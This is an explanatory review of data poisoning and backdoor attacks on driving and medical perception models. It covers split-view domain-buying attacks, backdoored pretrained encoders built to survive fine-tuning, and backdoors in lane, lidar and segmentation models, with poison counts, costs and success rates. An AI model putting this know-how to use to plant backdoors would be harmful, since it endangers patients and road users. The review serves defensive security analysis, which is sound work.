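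A contributing hospital controls the scans it sends, and also the labels if the developer buys them with the scans. (In federated training, hospitals keep the scans and send model updates instead, which changes what an attacker there can do.) The attacker is more likely to be a single employee or an intruder than the hospital's management, since a contract names the hospital as the source. Professional Security's *How data poisoning works* argues that companies often ignore weak security at their partners until it's too late. The same applies to companies that sell driving footage.

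Storage is an obvious target for an outside intruder because it holds images and labels together. Professional Security cites an estimate that thieves stole 1.8 billion login credentials in the first half of 2025. Stolen credentials make a break-in easier, but the estimate doesn't show that anyone has used them to alter training data. The intruder also has to alter the files before the developer hashes them, unless nobody checks the hashes later.

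An attacker who tampers with a data logger, the computer in a test car that records sensor data, can usually alter the recordings before anyone labels them. Unless the logger signs each file as it writes it, the developer has no earlier version to compare the recordings with. The attacker still needs physical access to the car or a way into its software, and can alter only that car's recordings.

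An attacker can stage a scene without any access to the company by putting an object or a marking beside the road and waiting for test cars to film it. But the developer's annotators will label what they see. If the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign, they will label it as a stop sign, and the model will learn that the sticker doesn't matter. The attacker is therefore limited to clean-label poisoning, which typically needs more samples than poisoning with wrong labels. Ordinary stop signs that happen to have similar stickers also weaken the attack.

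### Public data that changes after the check

Some public datasets list the web addresses of images but don't include the images. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million addresses with captions, and its users download the images from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the images can change after the dataset's makers have looked at them. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and serve different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who train on it see different images.

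"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that an attacker who bought the lapsed domains with the lowest price per image could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total, because some websites had lapsed while the dataset was being compiled, which took nearly a year.

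Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still download these datasets by buying six domains for each of ten lists, serving only error messages and logging the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker of this kind controls the picture but not the caption, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing pictures alone can poison a model. They looked for captions that already suited their purpose, replaced 1,000 of the matching images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. In this targeted attack, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

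Dataset makers can close this route by keeping their own copy of the images, so that nobody can swap them by buying a domain. If copyright or cost prevents this, they can publish a cryptographic hash of each image when they first collect it, and users can discard every image that no longer matches. Six datasets added such hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. The hashes only help if users check them, and nearly all the popular download scripts for two older face datasets ignored the hashes provided.

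Rejecting images whose hashes have changed also discards a lot of data. In 2018, the Conceptual Captions dataset listed 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The websites had presumably just resized or recompressed most of the others. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep many of those images, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it. A carmaker that stores its own recordings avoids this problem, since it has no reason to change the files and can reject every mismatch.

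Freezing a dataset doesn't help if the poison is already there when the copy is made. Many AI developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are made on such a regular schedule that an attacker can predict when a given page will be copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited pages just before then could get bad text into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, ignoring practical obstacles such as blocked accounts. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot would keep the bad text even after they corrected the live page.

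Developers of perception models probably encounter web images mainly through third-party pretrained models. In medicine, they may also use public collections of scans. These usually come as files rather than lists of web addresses, but their origins can be just as unclear. *Dataset Collections* (2026) used perceptual hashes to compare public datasets of 3D medical images and found widespread and often undisclosed reuse of scans among them. A poisoned scan in one popular dataset could therefore appear in several others. A developer who combined these datasets for variety might train on the same poisoned scan several times and wrongly take its presence in several datasets as a sign that it is genuine.

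Resale makes a dataset's origin even harder to trace. *DIPBox* (2026) examined datasets with permissive or unspecified licences, including tumour data, and found exact duplicates among them. One was a trial subset meant to attract buyers for a complete dataset. The paper's concern is that someone could buy the full set, rework it and resell it without authorisation. Reselling would also suit a poisoner, because a reseller controls every image and label, and the buyer may have no way to contact the hospital where the scans came from.

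Some community datasets accept contributions from anyone. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes an attack on a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The attacker adds a trigger word to the instructions in existing recordings, so they don't need a robot. One experiment used a 1% poison rate, which would mean about 230 of the 22,900 episodes in the LeRobot community dataset. It is not known whether the attack works at that scale. If the number of poisoned episodes matters more than the rate, far fewer than 230 might be enough, since 1% of the paper's own 400-episode dataset is only four.

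### What selection does to the numbers

Suppose that a developer keeps a share s of the raw samples it collects, and that its reviewers then let through a share r of the poisoned ones. On average, an attacker has to submit:

samples to submit = samples needed / (s × r)

If an attacker needs 250 poisoned samples in the training set, the developer keeps one in 100 and the reviewers catch nothing, the attacker must submit 25,000 for an average of 250 to get in. Because the number kept varies by chance, submitting 25,000 gives only about an even chance of reaching 250. For a 95% chance, the attacker would have to submit about 27,700. If the reviewers caught half of the poisoned samples, the attacker would have to submit 50,000 to get an average of 250 in.

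An employee of the developer could supply 25,000 files without much difficulty, but someone who stages scenes by the road would struggle to. A test car that drives past a sign might have it in view for five seconds and take ten pictures a second. At 50 pictures per pass, the attacker needs 500 passes to reach 25,000 pictures, of which the developer would keep about 250. The attacker could instead prepare 50 signs and wait for ten passes at each, but someone would probably notice the same sticker on 50 signs. Software that removes near-duplicates would increase the number of passes needed, because it would discard most repeat pictures of a sign in the same light.

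The attacker needs fewer samples if the selection favours unusual ones, as it often does in driving. If the developer keeps one in five of the scenes that its software scores as rare, the attacker has to submit only 1,250 such scenes. An outsider could try to produce them with odd objects, bad weather or darkness, but wouldn't know the scoring rule or see which samples the developer kept. Rare scenes are also the ones that engineers are most likely to check by hand.

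Medical developers probably keep a larger share, because they pay for scans that meet criteria they set in advance. If they keep half, the attacker must supply 500 scans to get 250 into the training set, or 40 to get 20 in. In a field with small datasets, 500 altered scans from one hospital would be a lot, but 40 might not be.

Selection only hinders attackers who tamper with data before it takes place. An annotation supplier receives images that the developer has already selected, so each wrong label reaches training unless a reviewer corrects it. The same is true of changes an intruder makes to the final archive. An employee who runs the selection can pick the poisoned clips.

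### What has happened so far

No deliberate poisoning of a driving or medical perception model outside an experiment is widely known. Records of attacks on AI systems are sparse in general. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and counted 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Many happened because someone neglected ordinary good practice in security or privacy. The published accounts gave too little detail about the companies and their systems for a thorough study of the attackers' motives.

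*Position* (2024) proposes a common format for reporting AI security incidents and likewise concludes that such incidents "seem not to occur widely". Its examples include malicious software packages, malware that got past AI detectors, reverse-engineered models and manipulated search results. None of these involves the training data of a perception model.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of split-view poisoning by searching two of their datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, one domain matched this pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they found no matching domain, although more than 175 million images had changed since the dataset's release. The paper's publication has since made the attack's low cost widely known, so the negative result is less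 reassuring than it was.

In driving, the nearest thing to a poisoning incident comes from the same anonymous reports as the labeller story. Two practitioners described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. Neither was convinced that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, and even if someone had, tampering with the training data would be only one of several possible explanations.

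This lack of cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes, because nobody is likely to notice a working backdoor until someone uses the trigger. If a car then ignored a stop sign, investigators might well blame an ordinary recognition error. A developer who found poisoned samples before release would also have little reason to announce it. Still, security companies earn money by finding and publicising attacks, and they too have little to report. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* gives two dated examples. One is a model package on the sharing site Hugging Face that stole data from the computers of people who ran it. The other involves training data but is a simulation, in which researchers tested an attack on a public collection of text.

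One survey seems to contradict all of this. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reported that 26% of organisations had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* noted that such attacks had until then seemed more theoretical than widespread. IO (also known as ISMS.online), which sells security and compliance management software, sponsored the survey. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers in the UK and US in July and August 2025.

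Respondents answered a question about what types of security incident, if any, their business had experienced in the last 12 months. They could answer without knowing which model was affected or how anyone found out. A manager who had heard about a chatbot giving strange answers could reasonably have chosen data poisoning. The question also covers AI of every kind, and many of these businesses presumably use AI products without training any models, so they have no training data to poison.

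The survey's other answers give more reason for doubt. Respondents reported poisoning almost as often as phishing (30%) and much more often than ransomware (19%), even though ransomware attackers reveal themselves by demanding money and poisoning is hard to detect even for specialists. 71% also said that their organisation had been fined for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules within the past year, but British and American regulators don't announce nearly enough fines for that to be true. The share reporting no fine rose from 0% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. A survey with results like these can't establish that a quarter of companies have suffered a rare and technically difficult attack, though it is much better evidence that security managers have heard of data poisoning and worry about it.

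### Costs and motives

Grosse and colleagues note that attackers weigh what an attack requires against what they gain from it, and by that standard other attacks compare well with poisoning. Gupta and Passerone list many ways to fool a driving vision system without tampering with the system itself. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. Others made patches that look harmless by day but light up in a car's headlights and disrupt sign recognition at night. A phantom pedestrian shown on an electronic display can make a car brake hard. Researchers have also used a pattern that looks like dirt on the road to make a lane-centring system steer the car to the left.

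Someone who wants to cause a crash can try these methods on a rented car and see immediately whether they work. A poisoner has to act months or years before the model reaches the road, without knowing whether the developer selected the samples, whether the model learned from them, or whether a later version will still contain the backdoor. They can find out only by testing the trigger on a finished car, when it is too late to fix a failed attempt.

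Criminals can already make money from hospitals with ransomware, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and pays within days or weeks. Anyone who wanted to harm a particular patient and had access to the hospital's systems could change that patient's scan or record directly, so they would have little reason to poison the software's training data.

A backdoor's main advantage is scale. It would be in every car or hospital that ran the model, and the trigger could be an object that nobody would think of removing. Reflecting sunlight onto a sign with a mirror affects only that sign, and only while the sun is out. The difference matters little to a vandal or an ordinary criminal, but a state that wanted the option of disrupting another country's traffic might value it. An extortionist might too, but would have trouble getting paid. They would have to demonstrate the backdoor to prove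 it exists, which would give the developer examples of the trigger to search for in the archive and train against.

Poisoning is easiest for people who already handle the data. An annotator with a grudge doesn't need to break in or use special equipment. But that person probably just wants to hurt the employer, and careless or random labels do that with less effort than a hidden trigger. The labellers who saw automation as a threat seem to have concluded this. An attacker who has a use for a backdoor and can wait for it would more likely recruit such an annotator or get someone hired by the supplier. Even if a carmaker blocked all third-party access to its archive, it would still accept that person's labels.

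## Does clean in-house data protect a model built on pretrained weights?

Clean in-house data only partly protects a model built on pretrained weights. Many perception models start from these weights, which are the parameters of a model that someone else trained on other data. The developer then fine-tunes that model on its own images. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned third-party models. The developer's checks on suppliers and labels don't cover the earlier training data, which the developer has usually never seen. Nobody can tell by reading the weights whether that data included, for example, images of stop signs with stickers on them.

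An attacker can put a backdoor into pretrained weights by poisoning the original provider's training data or by altering the weights directly, either as a dishonest provider or by republishing a doctored copy of a well-known model. An attacker who controls the weights can also design the backdoor to survive the developer's later training, which is much harder to do through poisoned data alone.

### From encoder to classifier

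The pretrained part of a vision model is usually an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The developer adds a small classifier that learns which feature vectors belong to which class. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed how a backdoor passes from one to the other. They adjusted a clean encoder f into a backdoored encoder f′ that met three conditions as closely as possible:

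f′(any image + trigger) ≈ f′(reference image)

f′(reference image) ≈ f(reference image)

f′(clean image) ≈ f(clean image)

The reference image is an ordinary picture of the class the attacker wants, such as a priority road sign. Images with the trigger therefore get the features of a priority sign, while other images keep roughly the features they had. When the developer trains the classifier on clean, correctly labelled signs, the classifier learns to associate those features with the label "priority sign". It then gives that label to almost any image with the trigger, so training on clean data completes the backdoor.

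Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP encoder and trained a classifier on top of it to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. When a white square covered 5% of the image, the classifier labelled it "priority sign" 99.33% of the time, compared with 5.37% with the original encoder. Accuracy on clean signs fell only from 82.36% to 82.14%. In another test, one encoder carried backdoors for three different tasks at once, and each succeeded at least 93% of the time. A single backdoored encoder could therefore affect the products of many companies.

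The attacker doesn't need the developer's data but must guess a class the developer will use. The developer's classifier must also recognise the reference image. On a dataset of everyday objects, one reference image of a truck gave a success rate of 99.7%, while two others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier misclassified them. Using all three together gave 99.2%.

Backdoors from poisoned data are less predictable. Carlini and Terzis found that their backdoor could work when CLIP classified images by comparing them with captions, but fail when a separate classifier used the same encoder's features. They did not establish why.

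### What retraining removes

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the developer trained only the small classifier. Many developers also retrain some or all of the encoder, which removes simpler backdoors. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a developer adapting a backdoored model from German to US traffic signs with about 3,650 images. The developer kept six of the eight layers frozen, and the attack succeeded every time. In a 16-layer face recognition model with a backdoor at layer 14, the attack's success rate fell to 0% once the developer retrained any earlier layer. But retraining more layers also reduced accuracy, because about 6,000 photographs were too few for so many parameters.

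The closest test of ordinary poisoning is in *CleanCLIP*, by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023). They trained a CLIP model on 3 million captioned pictures, 1,500 of them poisoned, and it put about 99% of triggered images in the attacker's class. They then fine-tuned the image encoder on clean labelled images and measured how far the trigger moved an image's feature vector, on a scale where 0 means no change in direction. The average distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model, 0.71 after fine-tuning and 0.4 in a model that had never seen poison, so fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the excess over the clean model. Bansal and colleagues describe the backdoor as erased, which is roughly right, although the trigger still moved the features more than in a clean model.

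How much a backdoor fades depends partly on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. For a short run with small steps, an upper limit is approximately:

distance moved ≲ number of steps × learning rate × initial gradient

The initial gradient measures how strongly the new task pushes the weights to change when training starts. The weights stay close to the attacker's values if the run is short, the learning rate is low or the new task is close to the original one. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) give this limit on how far the weights move, but caution that it doesn't by itself explain why a backdoor survives.

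Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which weights change. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) compared backdoors in different parts of a model that controls robots from images and instructions. After the user's fine-tuning, a backdoor spread over the whole model succeeded 42.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.8% for one confined to the parts that fine-tuning changes most. Developers who save money with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, probably remove less of the backdoor, as *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports for language models.

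### A backdoor designed to survive

Jin and colleagues' attack targets developers who fine-tune the whole model. The attacker simulates the developer's fine-tuning on similar data and releases weights in which the backdoor is dormant. Fine-tuning on clean data then activates it. On a set of satellite and aerial images, the attack's success rate rose from 0.01% in the released weights to 87% after fine-tuning, so testing the downloaded weights with the attacker's own trigger would not have revealed the backdoor.

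They also tested the attack on microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, with "no tumour" as the attacker's chosen answer. The developer fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on clean images from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, whose images tended to be darker. The model answered "no tumour" for 91.9% of triggered images, but that figure overstates the attack's effect because it includes images without a tumour. Among images with a tumour, the trigger changed a correct answer to "no tumour" 71.8% of the time. With DINOv2, a newer encoder, the figure was 40.5%.

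Jin and colleagues also ran older attacks on the same task. The method from *Regula Sub-rosa* changed only 1.9% of the tumour images on ResNet-50, but two others changed 58% and 63%. Retraining every layer on clean hospital data is therefore not a dependable defence, even against older attacks.

More clean data didn't help much either. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the success rate stayed between 52% and 58% whether the developer had 8 or 200 times as many images as the attacker. The backdoor weakened when the developer's images looked very different from the attacker's. It worked on 45% of house-number images but on only 0.04% of images after a developer had fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same. It also weakened when the developer's data included the images the attacker had poisoned, with their correct labels. Including three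 quarters of those images cut the success rate from 99.6% to about 6%, and including all of them cut it to zero. Such overlap would be rare unless both sides had used the same public dataset.

These results apply better to hospitals than to roads. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Someone with access to a hospital's image archive could add it to a file, but nobody could reproduce it with a sticker on a road sign. Jin and colleagues also chose the pattern by trying it on models fine-tuned without a backdoor, so part of its effect may not depend on the doctored weights. Most of the vision experiments test whole-image classification. A detector or segmentation model has more layers to train on top of the encoder, which could weaken the trigger's effect on the output.

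### Adapting a medical model with a few images

Some medical developers leave the pretrained model frozen and use prompt learning instead. The model compares an image with short texts, such as "histopathology patch of" followed by a tissue type, and picks the best match. Prompt learning replaces the fixed words with a few learned vectors, which need very little training data.

*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024) showed that a backdoor can enter when a prompt is learned for a pretrained model. In its hypothetical scenario, a hospital sends a few labelled images to a service provider and gets a learned prompt back. The hospital's images and the pretrained weights are clean, but the dishonest provider adds a trigger to some of the images, changes their labels and trains the prompt on the resulting set. The trigger consists of a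 small patch in the corner and faint noise over the whole image, which the provider tunes together with the prompt.

Hanif and colleagues tested four medical models, each on three datasets of chest X-rays or tissue images, with 32 images per class. The attack succeeded 90.4% to 100% of the time across the 12 combinations. Clean accuracy mostly stayed close to that of a clean prompt, but on one X-ray dataset it dropped from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a hospital might notice. For a tissue dataset with nine classes, Hanif and colleagues report poisoning 8 of 288 images and call this 5%, although it is 2.8%. At a nominal rate of 1%, or at most about three images, the attack on one of the models still succeeded 58.6% of the time. It failed almost completely with two images per class.

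These figures apply to an attacker who runs the training. Someone who can only add images to the hospital's dataset can't tune the noise and the prompt together. The nearest comparison is an ordinary fixed patch, which succeeded 15% to 100% of the time across the same 12 combinations. A few poisoned scans might therefore be enough for an outsider too, but this depends heavily on the model and the data.

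A poisoned prompt can also work on a model it wasn't made for. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) moved prompts and triggers between models without changing them. A backdoor made on MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, was nearly as effective on the broader BioMedCLIP as one made on BioMedCLIP itself, but backdoors moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP weakened considerably.

Khan and colleagues then tried to repair the prompts by learning a new one from a small clean dataset while pushing it away from the suspect one. In the best case, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%, but the median over the 12 combinations was still about 40%. One possible reason is that the tuned noise misleads the frozen encoder by itself, so changing the prompt could not remove the whole effect. Hospitals can at least avoid the dishonest provider by learning the prompt themselves. This takes little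 hardware, as Khan and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

### Checking or replacing the weights

A developer has several options, which it can combine.

| Option | What it helps against | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose weights with documented data | Careless or unknown sources | Poison hidden in the documented data | Fewer models to choose from |
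| Compare the file's hash with the original publisher's | Doctored copies | A dishonest publisher, or poison in the publisher's data | A few minutes |
| Test the encoder for backdoors | Some known kinds of backdoor | Backdoors designed to stay hidden | Computing time, expertise and some clean data |
| Retrain more of the model | Many backdoors learned from poisoned data | Backdoors designed to survive | More labelled data, or lower accuracy |
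| Train from scratch on in-house data | All inherited backdoors | Poison in the in-house data | A very large dataset, much computing and often lower accuracy |

Documentation helps less than it would for a small dataset because software, not people, selects most of the data for large pretrained models. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how software selected data for DINOv2 by searching 1.2 billion web images for ones that resembled pictures in trusted collections and keeping 142 million. This process selects for relevance and variety, and a poisoned image can meet both criteria.

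Gupta and Passerone propose a detector for this stage. A pretrained model turns each image into features, and a simple classifier uses them to label the image normal or poisoned. The best version made no mistakes on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on. But its "poisoned" images were pictures with adversarial noise, which is computed to make a model misclassify them. These pictures made up half of the test set. Backdoor samples would look different and be far rarer. If 300 of 142 million images were poisoned, a detector that wrongly flagged one clean image in 1,000 would produce 142,000 false alarms.

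Tests of the finished weights have had mixed results. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, searches for a small pattern that would push any image into a given class. Jin and colleagues ran it on five of their backdoored encoders and it flagged none. After fine-tuning, it flagged one, but its list of suspicious classes didn't include the right one. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a more specialised method that reconstructs a likely trigger, then trains the model to answer correctly when that trigger is present. When Jin and colleagues adapted it to their attack, it caught all five backdoored CLIP models and cut the attack's success rate to 2.15%. It works only on CLIP models, and none of the tests they tried works as well on other encoders.

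Further training can also partly undo a repair. When Jin and colleagues removed the less active neurons from a fine-tuned model, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. More training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack's success rate to 48%. A developer therefore needs to test the model after all training has finished, not just when it is downloaded.

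Repairing a poisoned model also takes clean data. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) notes that defences for CLIP assume about 250,000 clean image-text pairs. OpenAI's original training set was 1,600 times larger, but most hospitals could not assemble even 250,000 pairs. The paper's method removed a striped trigger that the repair procedure of Bansal and colleagues had missed, even when it used synthetic data. Synthetic data might therefore reduce the need for real clean data.

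Training from scratch is the only option that rules out inheritance, but the loss of accuracy can be large. Without further training, the poisoned CLIP models that Bansal and colleagues trained on 3 million pairs correctly classified about 19% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Gupta and Passerone cite 79.2% for a model trained on a billion pairs, though some of the gap probably comes from differences between the models. A carmaker with hundreds of millions of its own video frames could pretrain an encoder on them and apply its own controls to that stage. A company with 5,000 scans has too little data to do this, so it will usually have to download weights from the original publisher, check the hash, retrain as much of the model as its data allows and test the result.

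## What has been shown on driving perception?

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that find lane lines, detect cars with lidar, label every pixel of a street scene and answer questions about what a car's cameras record. In one experiment 20 poisoned images were enough, but most used hundreds or thousands, and the attacker could usually change both the images and their labels. Three teams tried their triggers outdoors, with mixed results. Only one of these teams let a vehicle steer by the poisoned model, so the evidence that a backdoor can cause a wrong detection is much stronger than the evidence that it can cause a crash.

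### Lane detection

Lane detectors are an attractive target because a car may steer directly by their output. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted what they describe as the first backdoor in a lane detector. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one lying on its side. They found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so ordinary roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor.

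One study of lane detection used TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 labelled training images. The researchers pasted traffic cones into between 20 and 100 of these (0.6% to 2.8%) as a backdoor trigger and redrew a lane line so that it bent the wrong way. They then trained four detectors of different designs and measured the angle between the road's true direction and the direction each detector predicted. With the cones in view, detectors without a backdoor were off by 1 to 3 degrees, while those trained with 20 poisoned images were off by 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the design. Using 100 poisoned images instead of 20 made little difference, so the minimum for this trigger may be below 20. The errors on clean images barely changed.

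Han and colleagues also report a success rate of about 96%, but they consider the angle more informative because two attacks with the same success rate can send a car in very different directions.

This version of the attack requires an attacker who can change both the image and its label. The paper names data vendors and annotation suppliers as possible attackers, but a supplier that can only draw labels couldn't paste the cones into the image.

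In a second version of the attack, the attacker alters only the images. Developers usually shrink camera images before training, and the software may compute each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. An attacker can change just those pixels, so that the full-size image looks normal but becomes a different image when shrunk. In the experiment, an annotator would see a right-hand bend with no cones and correctly label it as a right-hand bend. The model would then train on a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand one. Han and colleagues built these images from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends, and the backdoored detectors were off by 21 to 35 degrees.

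This attack would suit a company that sells raw footage, which had seemed limited to weaker attacks. The company has to know or guess how the developer shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that the researchers examined used one of two common methods. But anyone who looks at the images after shrinking can see the cones and the wrong lanes. Randomly cropping or rotating images before shrinking them might also prevent the attack, although the researchers did not test this.

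The outdoor tests used a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The ground vehicle detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. The paper presents these runs in pictures and videos but doesn't give the number of attempts, so they show that the attack can work outdoors but not how often.

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to make the trigger less conspicuous. The team, partly based at the Chinese carmaker Changan, used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a small cone to the road where the detector was most sensitive. This requires a better-informed attacker, who can see the training set and knows which detector the developer will use.

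In most tests, Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images, about 360 in TuSimple and nearly 8,900 in CULane, a larger dataset with many busy city streets. One of their backdoors shifted every lane sideways by 60 pixels. They defined attack success as the share of lane points that landed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them, so the attack could hardly score higher than the detector's ordinary accuracy. On CULane, the detector LaneATT had an attack success rate of 74.2% and a clean accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 75.0% without a backdoor. On TuSimple, attack success was 91.6% and clean accuracy was 95.7%. Liao and colleagues conclude that CULane is harder to attack, but much of the gap may arise because the detector places fewer lanes correctly there, with or without a trigger.

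When they lowered the poison rate to 1% on CULane, the attack still had success rates of 64% and 68% against the two detectors they tested. They report that 1% was 177 poisoned images, but 1% of the 88,880 training images they list would be 889. Either number is well above the 20 images that Han and colleagues needed, although the two studies measure success too differently for a direct comparison.

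Real cones worked less well than generated ones. In 100 photographs taken on four closed roads, by day and by night, the attack's success rate against LaneATT fell to 57%. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions lowered it to between 45% and 49%. Shrinking the mud patch from 40 pixels across to 10 cut the success rate from 74% to 32%, which suggests that a small object on the road would have little effect until the car was close to it. None of these tests used the detector's output to steer a vehicle.

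### Hiding a car from lidar

A lidar detector detects clusters of points shaped like cars and draws a box around each one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), trained detectors to miss any car with a large object on its roof. In the poisoned samples, they added the points that a ball would produce and deleted the car's box. They assumed an attacker who supplies lidar recordings and their boxes and knows the detector's design, but has no access to anyone else's data.

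The clean training set held 3,187 frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, so poison rates of 2% to 14% mean adding roughly 65 to 520 poisoned frames, each of which may contain several altered cars. At 2%, the detector missed more than half of the cars with the trigger. At 14%, with a ball 80 centimetres across, it missed 92%, but only 74% when the ball was at a random point on the roof.

With the largest ball, the backdoor lowered the detector's recall (the share of real cars it finds) on clean frames by 7 percentage points. The paper describes the backdoored detector as similar to a clean one, but a carmaker that compares each new version with the last would probably investigate a drop of that size.

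A car without a box is also easy to spot in the training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore designed clusters of points that the detector treats much like cars but don't look like cars to people. They put the trigger on these fake cars, left them without boxes, and kept the real cars correctly labelled. At a 14% poison rate, this hid 75% of real cars with the trigger. They also asked 50 people recruited online to find all the vehicles in 50 frames, and only 13.5% of the observations picked out the fake ones. Honest annotators would presumably leave the fake cars without boxes too, so a supplier of raw recordings might use this method without touching any labels. Trained lidar annotators might be harder to fool than the recruits.

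The outdoor test was the most thorough in this group. The researchers mounted a lidar on a car and drove it towards a Honda saloon with a cargo bag on its roof, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The backdoored detector missed the Honda in 96% of 187 frames, or 94% when the poisoned data used fake cars. When the Honda was moving, the rates were 95% and 93%. The researchers scored each frame separately and did not connect the detector to the brakes.

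The trigger did not have to match exactly. A detector trained with the cargo bag as the trigger still missed the Honda in 76% of frames when it carried a suitcase or a cardboard box on its roof instead. This makes the attack easier to carry out. It also makes the attack harder to hide, because people often carry luggage on their roofs, and a carmaker with enough ordinary footage of loaded cars would find that its detector kept missing them.

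Such footage can also weaken the backdoor during training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding correctly labelled frames of cars with balls, cylinders and boxes on their roofs, as many as there were poisoned frames. The attack success rate dropped from 94% to 77%. Using only boxes, the closest match to the cargo bag, lowered it to 72%. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have to guess which objects to add. But a large fleet records loaded cars anyway, and if correctly labelled frames of them greatly outnumbered the poisoned frames, the effect might be much stronger than in this test.

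The attack's success also depended on the detector. The same attack succeeded 83% of the time on PointPillars, a widely used detector, and 63% of the time on VoxelNet. The researchers suspect that VoxelNet resisted better because its training procedure already varies the point clouds at random.

### Relabelling pixels

Segmentation models label every pixel, which gives an attacker finer control. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) added faint circles or triangles to street images and changed the matching pixel labels. Depending on the attack, the trigger made the model label cars as people, cars as road, road as cars, or pavement as road. The attacker needs to alter images and labels but doesn't need to know the victim's model, and can choose the trigger by testing it on their own model.

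The main results come from BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 images labelled pixel by pixel. At a 20% poison rate (up to 2,000 images), the attacks changed 91% to 98% of the targeted pixels as intended. At a 5% poison rate (up to 500 images), they changed 85% to 93%. Earlier segmentation attacks typically used poison rates above 5%, but even 5% is a very large share for an attacker who supplies only part of a company's data.

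These averages are for the easiest targets. Zhang, Tian and colleagues found that the attack works best when the model already represents the two classes similarly, so they chose pairs such as car and road. When they tried to erase other objects, the success rate was 75% for pedestrians, 41% for riders and 1% for trains, which are very rare in the dataset. The most alarming use of this backdoor, making a pedestrian disappear, therefore has a noticeably lower success rate than the averages.

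The attack also works best when the trigger is on the target itself. A circle at the centre of a car erased 94% of the car's pixels, while one elsewhere in the image erased 70%. An attacker could fairly easily put a trigger on their own car, but not on a passing pedestrian.

The paper concludes that the attacks largely preserve normal performance, but this is true of only one of its three main models. Segmentation researchers usually measure performance by how well the predicted and true regions overlap, averaged over the classes. For ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three, this score was 63.2% without a backdoor and between 62.6% and 63.1% with one. For PSPNet, an older model, it fell from 58.9% to between 49.1% and 57.8%. A developer would almost certainly notice a loss of nearly ten points.

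More selective versions of the attack could be harder to find by chance. In one, the model missed only the car with the trigger and still detected the others, with a success rate of 91%. In another, the trigger worked only on red cars, with a success rate of 92%. Fine-tuning the poisoned models on clean images amounting to 10% of the dataset reduced the success rates only to roughly 50% to 60%.

The researchers argue that an attacker could print the trigger as a sticker, but their results come from shapes blended into image files at partial transparency. The experiments with cones suggest that using real objects as triggers instead can substantially reduce an attack's success.

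### Models that answer questions about the road

Some newer driving systems use image-language models, which answer written questions about camera images, such as whether it is safe to turn. Developers usually fine-tune an existing model on driving questions, so an attacker can target this dataset, which is much smaller than the model's original training data.

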